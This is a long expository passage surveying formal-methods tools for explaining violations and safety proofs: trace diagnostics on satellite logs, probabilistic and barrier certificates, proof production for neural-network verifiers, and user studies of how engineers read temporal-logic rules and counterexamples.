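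Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that marks whether the current instant contributes to a violation, and a second version that measures how far it is from contributing. The first version separates the two episodes of speeding. The second also shows the car slowing down, and neither needs much more computation than the standard monitor. Both seem clearly better for live supervision, because an operator usually needs to know whether the system is in trouble now.

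### The smallest piece of evidence

A verdict of "false" explains little about a long log. Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) studied 361 logs from a satellite in orbit, averaging 438,224 records each, in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*. An engineer with only a verdict would have to search those records by hand. Robustness doesn't help much either. Bartocci and colleagues (2021) explain that testing tools use robustness to steer a simulated system towards a violation, but that it gives no useful information for debugging the model afterwards.

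One remedy is to cut the log down to the part that proves the violation. In *Trace Diagnostics Using Temporal Implicants*, Ferrère, Maler and Ničković (2015) look for a minimal portion of the signal that implies the violation. In logic, an implicant is a partial set of facts that forces a formula's value, and in a temporal implicant those facts are the signal's values at particular times.

The method works down through the formula. One bad instant is enough to prove that an "always" rule fails, and one failing half is enough for an "and". An "eventually" rule fails only if the condition is false throughout the interval, so the proof has to include the whole interval. Suppose the tank has to be at level 1 or lower within twenty seconds of reaching 4. The readings 4, 3 and 2 at 40, 50 and 60 seconds prove the breach, and all three are needed. If the middle reading were missing, the level might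 have dropped to 1 at 50 seconds.

A minimal proof can leave out important information. When the tank overshoots twice, either reading of 4 proves that it broke the rule "at most 3", so a minimal proof includes only one. That is enough for an investigator who only has to establish that a violation happened. An investigator who wants to know how often it happened can use another method, epoch diagnostics, which collects all the instants that contribute to the violation.

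Boufaied and colleagues object that such explanations grow with the number of parts in the formula, so engineers can hardly follow the explanation for a complicated rule. They also report that nobody had evaluated these methods on realistic case studies. They couldn't run the comparison because the one tool that supported such signals, AMT 2.0, was no longer publicly available, and its successor, RTAMT, lacked the diagnosis feature.

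### A catalogue of ways to fail

Boufaied and colleagues' specification language has ready-made patterns for common requirements, such as "the signal has a spike" or "the signal rises to a value". They list the ways a signal can fail each pattern, 34 in all, and define what to report for each one.

One requirement in the paper is that the angle between the satellite's orbital plane and the direction of the Sun must show at least one spike smaller than 90° and shorter than half a second. A signal can fail because its spikes are too large or too long, or because it has no spike and is constant, only falls or only rises. The tool checks these causes in order and reports the first that applies. If the spikes are too large, it gives the time and size of the one closest to passing. In a log with spikes of 153.5° and 203.5°, an engineer would learn that the closest was 153.5°, which is much more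 useful than learning only that the requirement failed.

The main test used the 361 satellite logs and 98 rules, which took about 80 hours to write with the satellite's engineers. Logs broke rules in 14,940 log-and-rule pairs. Given one minute for each pair, the tool finished 12,051 (81%) and gave a diagnosis for all of those. The 84% in the paper's abstract includes two extra datasets made by altering some of the rules. In a smaller test on a car's fuel controller, the tool diagnosed all ten logs in 14 seconds in total. In one of those logs, the first value to break the limit of 0.007 was 0.0070278, which is hard to spot on a plot.

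Many of the violations behind the 12,051 satellite diagnoses were not faults in the satellite, because Boufaied and colleagues had checked every rule against every log, including launch rules against logs of normal operation. About 37% of the individual findings concerned only the rule's time window, often because the log ended before the window began. Even so, a quick explanation that a rule did not apply would spare an engineer a pointless search. Only nine of the 34 causes appeared in the satellite and fuel-controller data, and the altered rules brought this to 17.

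### Changing the rule instead of the run

A catalogue doesn't help when the failure isn't in it. In *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Caldas, Araujo and colleagues (2024) generate explanations by search instead. The causal methods for simulated cars changed the scene and reran the simulator. This is impossible with only a log, so Caldas and colleagues keep the log fixed and change the requirement.

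1. An engineer marks the parts of the rule that may change, such as a limit, a time bound or an "and", and sets a range for each.
2. An evolutionary search produces variants of the rule by random changes and recombination, and favours variants close to the original.
3. A checker determines which variants the recorded run obeys.
4. A learning algorithm summarises the results as a decision tree, for example "the run passes if the limit is above 120.006".

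The aim is to find which part of the rule the system violated, not to loosen the rule until the system passes. The 120.006 comes from a car with a speed limit of 120 miles per hour, so the engineer learns that the violation was tiny. For a rule this simple, however, the tree adds little to the robustness value, which a monitor computes in one pass. The search typically took 23 minutes.

The method is more useful for complicated rules. In one simulated scenario, another car tries twice to move into a self-driving car's lane. The rule requires the self-driving car to open up a sideways gap of more than one metre within a second when the other car is close and well into the lane. The tree showed that the run passes if the rule stops applying after about 4.7 seconds. The second attempt began at 4.5 seconds, so the car had responded to the first intrusion and ignored the second. This led to the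 discovery of a flag in the controller that recorded "evasion completed" and never reset. The tree gave only the time, so somebody who knew the controller had to work out what could differ between a first and a second attempt.

Caldas and colleagues report that after they corrected the flag, the car obeyed all four of their rules in all four scenarios. This is a little puzzling, because the car had previously broken a separate rule about braking in every scenario, and they don't explain how correcting the flag fixed that.

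The method was tested on 17 pairs of a log and a broken rule, from a simulated automatic transmission, a simulated line of cars and a robot. Each pair was tried with two choices of what could change, for a total of 34 experiments. The method produced a diagnosis in 29, and these mostly agreed with an expert's, though one of the 29 succeeded in only four of ten repeated runs. An earlier version of the paper, *Search-based Trace Diagnostic* (2024), had reported 33 of 34. The median time was 1.8 hours, and three experiments ran for five days without a result. Checking variants took almost all of that time. With a faster checker for a less expressive logic, one diagnosis took six minutes instead of 4.4 days.

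The catalogue tool of Boufaied and colleagues diagnosed only five of the 17 pairs, but took about a second or less for each. An engineer might sensibly try the catalogue first and use the search for whatever it can't diagnose.

The search also depends on what the engineer allows to change. When Caldas and colleagues left out a relevant part of a rule, the tree sometimes identified a different part as the cause, and sometimes the method found nothing. The analyst therefore has some influence on the answer, as with the causal models of car crashes.

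### When there is a model or source code

If investigators have a model of the system as well as a log, they can ask what would have prevented the violation. *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* (Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber, 2024) presents a method for doing this with rules in metric interval temporal logic, which puts time limits on operators such as "always" and "eventually". The method requires the system to be modelled as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks.

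In the paper's example, two identical components must never be in a critical section together, and each stays there for exactly three time units. The first enters at time 1 and the second at time 2, so they overlap. The method finds four causes, each sufficient on its own to explain how the overlap could have been avoided: the first component's short wait, the second's short wait, and each component's decision to enter. A delay can take infinitely many values, so no program could try them one by one. The method builds a model that contains all the alternative runs and uses a model checker to look for one without the violation. It uses the Halpern–Pearl idea of a contingency to handle backup causes, such as a later action by the first component that would have led to the same overlap.

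In eleven runs with 11 to 20 events, the causes contained between one and two events on average. Finding all of them took between 5 seconds and 26 minutes. However, the method may have to consider every subset of the events, and a satellite log has hundreds of thousands of records, so it is far from usable on one, even if somebody had the model.

*Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL* (Stratan, Mandrioli and Bianculli, 2025) uses source code to explain violations of rules about the values of program variables, such as "temp is always less than 10". If the program runs `x = 6` and then `temp = x + 5`, the rule fails at the second line, but the first line contributed. The paper's tool starts at the violation and works backwards through the code, across several functions if necessary, to the lines that supplied the value. It then uses the log to keep only the lines that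 ran.

The evaluation covered 112 rules in ten Python projects, 92 of them in a single robotics collection. For 102 rules, the tool cut the number of lines to inspect by more than 90%, and most diagnoses took less than seven minutes. Nearly all the lines it picked were relevant, but it missed others. Within the function where the violation happened, it found more than 90% of the relevant lines for 95 rules. Over the whole program, it did so for only 45, mainly because it doesn't follow global variables, class variables or individual list elements. The faulty line may therefore be missing from the short list a person inspects.

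### When and where, but not why

Every method that uses only the tank's log and the rule "at most 3" shows that the level was one too high at 40 seconds. An operator can learn from this when the rule failed, in which signal and by how much, but not whether the controller was slow or the pump's switch had jammed. A record of the pump's setting would help her find out, but she could see from the log that the controller used an old reading only if the log included which reading it used.

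Tracing through source code gets closer. If the tank's controller were a Python program and the rule concerned its pump command, the tool of Stratan and colleagues could lead an engineer to the line that uses the old level. With a neural controller, the same search would lead to the line that calls the network and to the inputs it received. The reason for the network's output is spread across its trained weights rather than written in any line of code. A diagnosis can still show an investigator which moment and inputs to examine first in a log with 400,000 records.

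None of these evaluations measured whether a diagnosis helps engineers find faults faster or more reliably. The satellite engineers helped define and validate the catalogue, so it probably contains things they want to know, but Boufaied and colleagues left a user study to future work. The expert in the study by Caldas and colleagues was a co-author who worked without seeing the tool's output. Stratan and colleagues wrote both the rules and the reference answers, and counted the lines left to read rather than the time spent reading them.

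## What does a proof certificate explain?

A certificate covers every run of a model, whereas a log or a counterexample covers only one. It gives people a reason to believe the verdict without trusting the program that produced it. It may also help them understand why the system is safe, but the tank example shows that a completely convincing certificate can give almost no insight.

### Two certificates for the same tank

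The invariant for the rule "never above 4" was *the level is at most 4, and at 4 the pump is off*. The four-part check of this invariant gives people a reason to believe that the rule holds, and the invariant's second clause explains why the water stops at 4.

The check uses only one fact about the controller's instructions, which is that the pump goes off after a level of 3. So an engineer could change the instructions for levels 0, 1, 2 and 4 in any way, and the tank would still never go above 4. The engineer couldn't learn this from a counterexample or a log, because each covers one run of one design.

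A different certificate for the same rule lists the seven states that the tank visits: levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the pump on, and levels 4, 3 and 2 with the pump off. The starting state is on the list, the successor of every state on the list is also on it, and no state on it has a level above 4, so the list is a valid inductive invariant. It is just as convincing as the two-clause one, but readers have to find the pattern themselves, and the list doesn't separate the instructions that matter from those that don't. If the controller switched the pump off after level 0, the tank would enter a state that is not on the list (level 1, pump off). The list would no longer work as a certificate, although the tank would still be safe.

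An explanation can also be good without proving anything. "The controller switches off at 3 and the water overshoots by one" is an example, because it proves nothing until somebody has checked every case.

### A boundary that no run can cross

A system with continuous motion has infinitely many states, so nobody can list them. A finite model can approximate the system, but such models tend to be slow to build or very large. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes an alternative, which is to look for a function on the states that obeys certain proof rules. If such a function exists, the system meets its specification.

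For safety, the function is a barrier certificate. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x). A function B is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. B never increases as the system moves, which means that B′(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 at every state.

B starts at or below zero and never rises, so it can't become positive, and the system can't reach an unsafe state.

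Take a system with dx/dt = −x, which starts with |x| ≤ 1 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. The function B(x) = x² − 2 passes all three tests:

- At the start x² is at most 1, so B is at most −1.
- In the unsafe region x² is at least 4, so B is at least 2.
- B changes at the rate 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is never positive.

Three lines of algebra cover infinitely many runs without anyone having to solve the equation of motion. The last line also explains the result, because it shows that the system always moves towards zero or stays there. The number 2 in B explains nothing, since any number from 1 up to, but not including, 4 would work equally well. B is zero where |x| is about 1.41, but no run from the permitted starting states goes beyond 1. An engineer could therefore read a correct proof and wrongly conclude that 1.41 is the real limit of the motion.

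Abate compares certificates of this kind with two older ones. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a system settles down. The function is a sort of stored energy that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. Computer scientists use a ranking function, which falls at every step and can't fall forever, to prove that a program stops. Engineers usually build Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of the system, so they tend to understand what the function represents. Abate's method trains a neural network to serve as the function, then uses a solver to check the rules at every state. The proof is just as sound, but engineers can't interpret a few thousand trained weights the way they can interpret energy.

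Failure to find a certificate does not prove that a system is unsafe. Under the rules, a system is safe if a suitable function exists, but a safe system may have no such function of the form the tool tried.

### When safety is a matter of chance

Many systems face random disturbances, and the most anyone can promise is that an accident is unlikely. The corresponding certificate is a function V with these properties:

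1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. From every safe state, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its present value.

A quantity that obeys condition 3 is a supermartingale. One example is a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, which may go up on a single bet but doesn't go up on average. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(x₀), the value at the start. If each run is stopped when it first becomes unsafe, V is at least 1 in the stopped runs and never negative in the others, so its average over all runs is at least the probability of becoming unsafe. That average can't be higher than V(x₀), because V doesn't go up on average.

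Suppose that at each step x either halves or grows by 30%, with equal odds, and that the starting and unsafe states are the same as before. Let V(x) = x²/4. A step multiplies x² by 0.25 or 1.69, an average of 0.97, so V falls by an average of 3% per step. V is at most 1/4 at the start and at least 1 once |x| reaches 2. The system therefore has at most a 25% chance of ever becoming unsafe. The actual chance from x = 1 is about 17%, so the bound is loose.

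This certificate shows that the system is fairly safe because the halvings outweigh the growth. V also gives an upper bound on the risk from the system's current state, which is about 6% at x = 0.5 and about 56% at x = 1.5. An operator could monitor this bound during a run, keeping in mind that the actual risk may be lower. Abate lists similar supermartingale results for other specifications, such as eventually reaching a target, or doing so without passing through an unsafe state.

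### Which part of the system makes the bound true?

The usual model for a system that involves both choice and chance is a Markov decision process. In each state, a strategy determines the action, and chance then determines the next state. A single run can't show that a probability is too high, so early work used sets of runs as counterexamples. These sets "tend to be huge", according to *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024).

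*Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) offers a more compact certificate, based on Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The weights prove that no solution exists, and anyone can check the proof by multiplying and adding.

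Suppose the claim is that the system reaches its goal with probability at least λ, whatever the strategy. The certificate gives each state s a number z(s) that satisfies

z(s) ≤ P(s, a, goal) + Σₜ P(s, a, t) · z(t)

for every action a, where P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t, and the sum covers all states t except the goal and failure. The starting state's number must be at least λ. Each z(s) is a cautious estimate of the chance of success from s, based on the estimates for the states that can come next. The method assumes that every run almost surely ends in either the goal or a failure. Otherwise, two states that only lead to each other could both have the value 1 without ever leading to the goal.

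A proof that a probability is at most λ reverses the inequalities. If the "goal" is an accident, the reversed inequalities are again the supermartingale condition, written out state by state. Funke and colleagues also give certificates for claims that *some* strategy achieves a bound.

A delivery drone is a simple example with no choices. It takes the main route 60% of the time, a back route 30% and a detour 10%. The middle column gives its probabilities of delivering the parcel.

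| State | True chance of delivery | Another certificate for "at least 50%" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Main route | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Back route | 0.80 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0 |

Both columns of numbers prove that the drone delivers at least half its parcels. The right-hand column is more informative because its zeros show that the claim would hold even if every flight on the back route and the detour failed. The start and the main route form what Funke and colleagues call a witnessing subsystem, a part of the system that meets the bound even if leaving it counts as failure.

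They prove that a set of states forms a witness if and only if some certificate is zero everywhere outside it, so the certificate with the most zeros gives the smallest witness. They describe this as linking "an abstract gadget", which serves only as proof, to a concrete object with diagnostic information. They also explain that the subsystem alone would make a poor certificate because checking that it meets the bound is as hard as checking the original system.

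A witness shows what is enough to meet the bound, which may not be necessary. If the claim is only that the drone delivers at least 20% of its parcels, the start and the back route also form a smallest witness, since 0.3 × 0.8 is 24%. Someone who saw only this witness might think the main route didn't matter. The sets of obstacles that were sufficient for a simulated car crash could mislead an engineer in the same way.

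Strong claims also need large witnesses. A proof that the drone delivers at least 80% of its parcels needs all four states, while a proof that it fails at least 5% of the time needs only the start and the main route, because that route alone gives a failure probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%. Funke and colleagues found the same pattern in models of two communication protocols, where witnesses for claims about every strategy grew towards the whole system as the bound approached the true probability. This is a problem for people who approve systems, because they mostly want proof that a system is very reliable, and a witness that includes nearly everything doesn't show them where to look.

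Finding the smallest witness is hard as well. Funke and colleagues prove that deciding whether a witness with at most k states exists is NP-complete, even without choices or loops. A computer can quickly check a proposed witness, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. The proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. Funke and colleagues turn the network into a random process that moves from the start to a point, and from there to one of the lines that touch it. With a limited number of states, the best witness uses points that share as many lines as possible, and a clique is the ideal case. A fast way to find smallest witnesses would therefore also be a fast way to find cliques. (If the process has the shape of a tree, a fast method does exist.)

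In the experiments, most exact searches reached the 30-minute time limit. A heuristic did much better, always taking less than five minutes on the models with choices, the largest of which had 36,850 states. It finds a certificate whose values have a small total, then penalises the small values more heavily and solves the problem again, which pushes many of them to zero. The resulting witnesses are valid but may not be the smallest.

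### Several objectives at once

Designers often have conflicting goals. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz give the example of asking whether a system can succeed at least 90% of the time while hitting an error no more than 20% of the time. If it can, the tool could return a strategy, but the user would then have to compute the resulting probabilities. With a certificate, the user only has to check some inequalities.

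*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends this to rules about endless behaviour, including everything that LTL can express. For a server, one might require that it serves every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. When a strategy can achieve all the objectives, the certificate has three parts:

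1. A division of the states that identifies the largest regions where the system can stay forever. Two numbers for each state prove that the system can get from anywhere in a region to anywhere else in it, and one number for each region proves that the region could not be larger.
2. Evidence of which objectives the system can satisfy together in each region.
3. A Farkas certificate for the probabilities of ending up in suitable regions.

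When no strategy can achieve all the objectives, the certificate has to prove that certain combinations are impossible. In one example, the system can satisfy either of two objectives in a two-state region, but not both, because one requires it to keep returning to a particular state forever and the other allows only finitely many visits to that state.

Proofs of impossibility can be very large. The certificates grow in proportion to the model but exponentially with the number of objectives. A better design probably can't avoid this, because deciding whether the system can satisfy a set of objectives together is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class in which every "no" answer has such a proof. Short proofs for every "no" answer to this problem would therefore mean that NP = coNP, and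 no one knows whether that is true.

In practice, producing certificates often took little extra time. For about 88% of the benchmark models, identifying and certifying the regions took less than 25% longer than just identifying them. Certifying whole queries at most doubled the running time in many cases, with a few much slower exceptions. Finding the smallest witness took far longer. Baier and colleagues tried twelve rules on a model with only 128 states, in which seven processes pass tokens around a ring. Within ten minutes, their new method found the smallest witness for nine of the rules, taking about six minutes for the slowest, while the older method found it for three.

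### Proving that a neural network has no bad input

The difference in size between the evidence for "yes" and the evidence for "no" is easiest to see with neural networks. A typical question is whether any input within a given range produces an output in a forbidden range. If the answer is yes, the counterexample is one input, and anyone can run the network on it to check the output. Until 2022, a verifier that answered no usually gave no evidence. Verifiers do long calculations with rounded numbers, so a wrong "no" is a real possibility.

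*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proofs to the Marabou verifier. The networks it studies are built from ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once we know which of the two each unit does, the network is a set of linear equations. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, and the proof is a tree of these cases with a contradiction at each leaf.

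Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first unit receives x₁ − x₂. The second receives −2 times the first unit's output, and its own output is the network's output. The question is whether the output can be between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof has three leaves:

- **First unit gives zero.** Then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, but it can't be less than 2 − 1 = 1.
- **First unit passes its input on, second gives zero.** Then the output is 0, which is less than 0.25.
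- **Both pass their inputs on.** Then the second unit's input is at least 0, but it equals −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

For the last leaf, the proof contains only the numbers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0. These are weights from Farkas' lemma, one for each of the network's five equations. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results reveals the contradiction.

A person would explain this network more briefly by pointing out that the first unit always gives at least 1, so the second always receives a negative number and the output is always 0. The tree only rules out the forbidden outputs, one case at a time, and does not include this explanation.

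The tree gets far too big to read for realistic networks, because in the worst case the number of leaves doubles with every ReLU. Isac and colleagues tested the method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with four properties each. Marabou found no bad input for 113 of the 180 combinations, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per proof. They note that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so a way to produce short proofs for every "no" would again show that NP = coNP.

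A computer can easily handle trees of this size. Producing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the problem. (The paper gives the average saving as "a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took a third of the time or two-thirds.) The check failed on 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs had no failures. A slower but more exact solver then confirmed the 77 leaves in under 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were correct, but only checking revealed that some of its proofs were wrong.

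### Who checks the checker?

A checker is also a program, and Isac and colleagues wrote theirs in C++ with the same kind of rounded arithmetic as the verifier. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). Imandra calculates with exact numbers, and its users can prove theorems about the same code they run.

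The central theorem is that if the checker accepts the weights at a leaf, the equations and bounds there have no solution. Desmartin and colleagues also proved that the two cases for a ReLU cover every possibility, and that the eight shortcuts Marabou uses to narrow its bounds are valid. They left it to future work to combine these results into a single theorem that any proof the checker accepts is correct.

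The extra assurance made checking much slower. On 90 problems from a robot navigation network, both checkers accepted every proof, but the C++ version took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra version about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, so a faster version may be possible.

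Even with a perfect checker, we would have to trust Imandra itself and the step that turns the network and the question into equations. In the experiments by Isac and colleagues, Marabou simplified each problem before it began recording the proof, so a mistake in the simplification could have gone unnoticed. Still, a small checker and one translation step are much easier to examine than an entire verifier.

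### Which certificates can a person read?

Proof certificates are only sometimes explanations. A fair test is whether a reader can use one to say why the system is safe and what would have to change to make it unsafe. The tank's two-clause invariant passes, as do the function x²/4 and, for a reader who knows a little calculus, x² − 2. All three are short and describe things the reader already cares about, such as a water level or a distance from zero.

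A Farkas certificate for 36,850 states is a long column of numbers that only a machine can use directly. A person may still learn something from the witness if it is small and its states have recognisable names. A proof tree for a neural network is harder to understand. An engineer who read all 13,000 leaves would find cases about individual units inside the network, and "unit 212 gives zero" doesn't correspond to anything about aircraft. A barrier certificate that is itself a neural network has the same problem. Translating such proofs into prose might not help, because they may not contain a short reason.

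The same fact has many certificates, and a tool could look for a readable one. For the tank, two clauses can replace a list of seven states, and for the drone, the zeros show the main route. But a readable certificate is usually much harder to find than a checkable one. Proofs for the collision-avoidance networks added about 6% to the running time, whereas the search for a smallest witness sometimes failed on a model with 128 states. A readable certificate may not even exist, since some systems may be safe only because each of thousands of separate cases happens to be safe.

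Someone approving a system may not need to read the proof. If she trusts the checker, she can concentrate on the model and the rule, which are usually shorter than the proof and are where her knowledge is most useful. She would then have good grounds to believe that the collision-avoidance network obeys the rule, but she couldn't say why. An engineer retraining the network who wants to know which changes are safe would get almost no help from the old proof and would have to run the verifier again.

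## Do people understand these artefacts?

A person approving a system can leave the proof to a machine, but still has to read the rule correctly and judge whether it is the right one. Anyone given a counterexample has to work out what went wrong. The few studies that have tested people on these tasks report much more encouraging results for finding faults than for judging rules.

### Finding a fault at Bosch

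*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) began with a survey of 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all of whom had some experience of formal methods. Of these, 44% found formal notation at least slightly hard to understand and 34% found it at least slightly easy. Even among the 11 self-rated experts, five called it hard and only three called it easy. One safety engineer wrote of LTL formulas, "Often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

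The engineers had more trouble with inconsistent specifications, in which requirements conflict. Thirty of the 41 found these at least slightly hard to identify, although many of them already used model checkers for this. Still, 35 thought formal verification would at least probably make systems safer.

The Bosch tool deals with one source of such conflicts. Designers give each component a contract, which lists what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. When they split a component into smaller parts, the parts' guarantees together have to be enough to deliver the original guarantee. A model checker can test this. If the test fails, it prints one long formula that combines the contracts, followed by a counterexample. The tool turns this output into an explanation, which adds:

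- the names of the components whose contracts conflict
- the conflicting guarantees, in stylised English ("Globally, it is always the case that…")
- highlighting on the part of each guarantee that causes the conflict
- a mark on the state and the variables where the counterexample goes wrong
- the value that the variable should have had.

For a power steering system, for example, the reader learns that the primary device is "Passive" in the third state when it should be "Master". Engineers still have to write the contracts beforehand and repair the design afterwards.

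In an experiment, thirteen of the engineers first saw raw model-checker output for a simple airbag system. Within fifteen days, after watching a video about the tool, they saw its explanation of a fault in a real Bosch product, an electronic power steering system.

| Engineers, out of 13 | Raw output (airbag) | Explanation (power steering) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
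| Named both of the components involved | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the inconsistent specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Identified only some of them | 1 | 4 |

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the tool. The experiment had no control group, and everybody saw the raw output first, so practice alone could explain part of it. The engineers answered anonymously, but they knew that colleagues had developed the tool and may have been polite about it. However, the tool was also at a disadvantage, because the second system was harder and the researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the raw output, which a model checker doesn't do.

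A more basic problem is that the explanation already names the conflicting guarantees and their components, and the questionnaire then asked the engineers to pick these out of a list. Much of the rise from four to nine could therefore come from people copying the right answer. A tool that supplies the right answer is useful, but copying it doesn't require much understanding. (Four of the 13 still picked only some of the specifications, which suggests that even the explanation was not easy to read.)

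The engineers' proposed repairs are better evidence, because the explanation doesn't contain a repair. With the raw output, five engineers identified at least some of the inconsistent specifications, and four of those five gave a correct reason and a correct repair. With the explanation, all 13 identified at least some, 11 gave a correct reason and nine gave a correct repair. So the explanation probably helped more people find the fault, but those who found it were no better at repairing it. The numbers are tiny, and the harder system may have hidden a benefit.

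All 13 engineers in Kaleeswaran and colleagues' study agreed that such an explanation saves time, but they worked remotely, so the researchers could not time them reliably. When asked whether they would use the approach in their own projects, five engineers answered negatively, four answered positively and four had no opinion. The usual objection was that it didn't fit their current tools and processes. That is a problem of engineering rather than comprehension, but it can still keep engineers from seeing the explanations and benefiting from them.

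### Reading a formula

The Bosch explanation presents its rules in English, but people who write or approve a specification often have to work with the formula itself. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) investigated how well they do this. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

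They surveyed students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. Some questions asked for a translation of a formula into English, and others for the reverse. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Writing was much harder than reading, and the most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". In the tank example, this would turn the rule G(level ≤ 3) into "level ≤ 3", which restricts only the first state. The tank starts at level 0, so a model checker would report that the rule holds, and nobody would see the overshoot. The people in this study could check only the grammar of what they wrote. A tool that displayed example runs might have helped them catch some of these errors.

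When reading formulas, students had the most trouble with "until". The LTL formula "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, and half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 later students showed signs of missing this. If the rule is "the alarm sounds until somebody resets it", a run in which the alarm sounds forever and nobody resets it is a correct counterexample. If a model checker returned that run, a reader with this misconception would see nothing wrong with it and might blame the tool.

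Logs cause extra difficulties because they end. On an endless run, a lamp that flashes forever is "always eventually" on, but it isn't "eventually always" on, because it never stays on. In a version of LTL for finite runs, both formulas mean that the lamp is on in the last entry. For *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected more than 3,000 responses about both versions over three years and sorted the errors into 14 categories. People at a research symposium also made mistakes, such as not seeing that a formula could rule out every run with more than two states.

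Translation into ordinary language, an obvious remedy, has problems of its own. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) summarises experiments by Rick Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, a formal specification language. The participants often fell back on the habits of everyday conversation, especially when the symbols referred to familiar things. One such habit is matching bias, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it shares words with the rule. Given the rule "if the pump is on, the level is at most 3", a reader with this bias would examine log entries with a level of 3 or less, although no such entry can break the rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than any particular training. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

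In another study of Z, by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols, but only 79% of those about logical implications and 63% of those about operations that the specification described incompletely. An approver needs to understand these harder parts of a specification as well as its symbols.

### Judging whether a rule is good enough

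Researchers often describe temporal logic as a way to make robots' behaviour interpretable. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but the authors. So Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL rule that limited the plans of the blue team. To win, Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red robots, which never moved. The participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. There were three possible answers:

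1. The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
2. The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
3. The rule is invalid, because a plan can obey it and still lose.

Each participant judged 30 rules and was paid extra for correct answers. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

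The participants were too inclined to approve rules. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong significantly more often than right about rules that allowed Blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Suppose a rule requires Blue to reach the flag by step 15 and be home by step 30, but doesn't keep it away from one red robot. Many plans that obey the rule win, but one runs into that robot, so the rule is invalid. A participant who imagines a sensible plan and sees it win has no reason to think of the losing one.

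This mistake is particularly bad for oversight, because the approver is there to catch rules that allow harm. Her confidence wouldn't help much in deciding which approvals to recheck, since participants overall were only negligibly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Those familiar with formal methods, whom an organisation would probably choose to sign off on its rules, tended to score somewhat better but were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

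The format of a rule made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. For a given case, some participants saw the raw formula, some saw indented English text and some saw a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text but didn't do significantly better with it. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem, and plain language may not be enough even when it is accurate. Machine-written explanations can't be assumed to be accurate. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, though all the rules were short compared with those a real robot would need.

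The 45% may not apply directly to professional approvers. The game was new to everyone, the training was brief and a wrong answer cost less than a dollar. Experts in formal methods also spend little of their working time checking rules by hand. But there is some other evidence of a bias towards approval. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of the first LTL study in which people judged whether a given run obeyed a given formula. People did better on this simpler task, except that students in the 2022 group who were shown a run that broke the formula were not significantly more often right than wrong.

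### Does it help to build examples?

If people approve bad rules because they think of only one plan, making them think of more plans might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested this with 55 people in a simpler game. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red robot. Each participant judged whether each of ten rules was valid.

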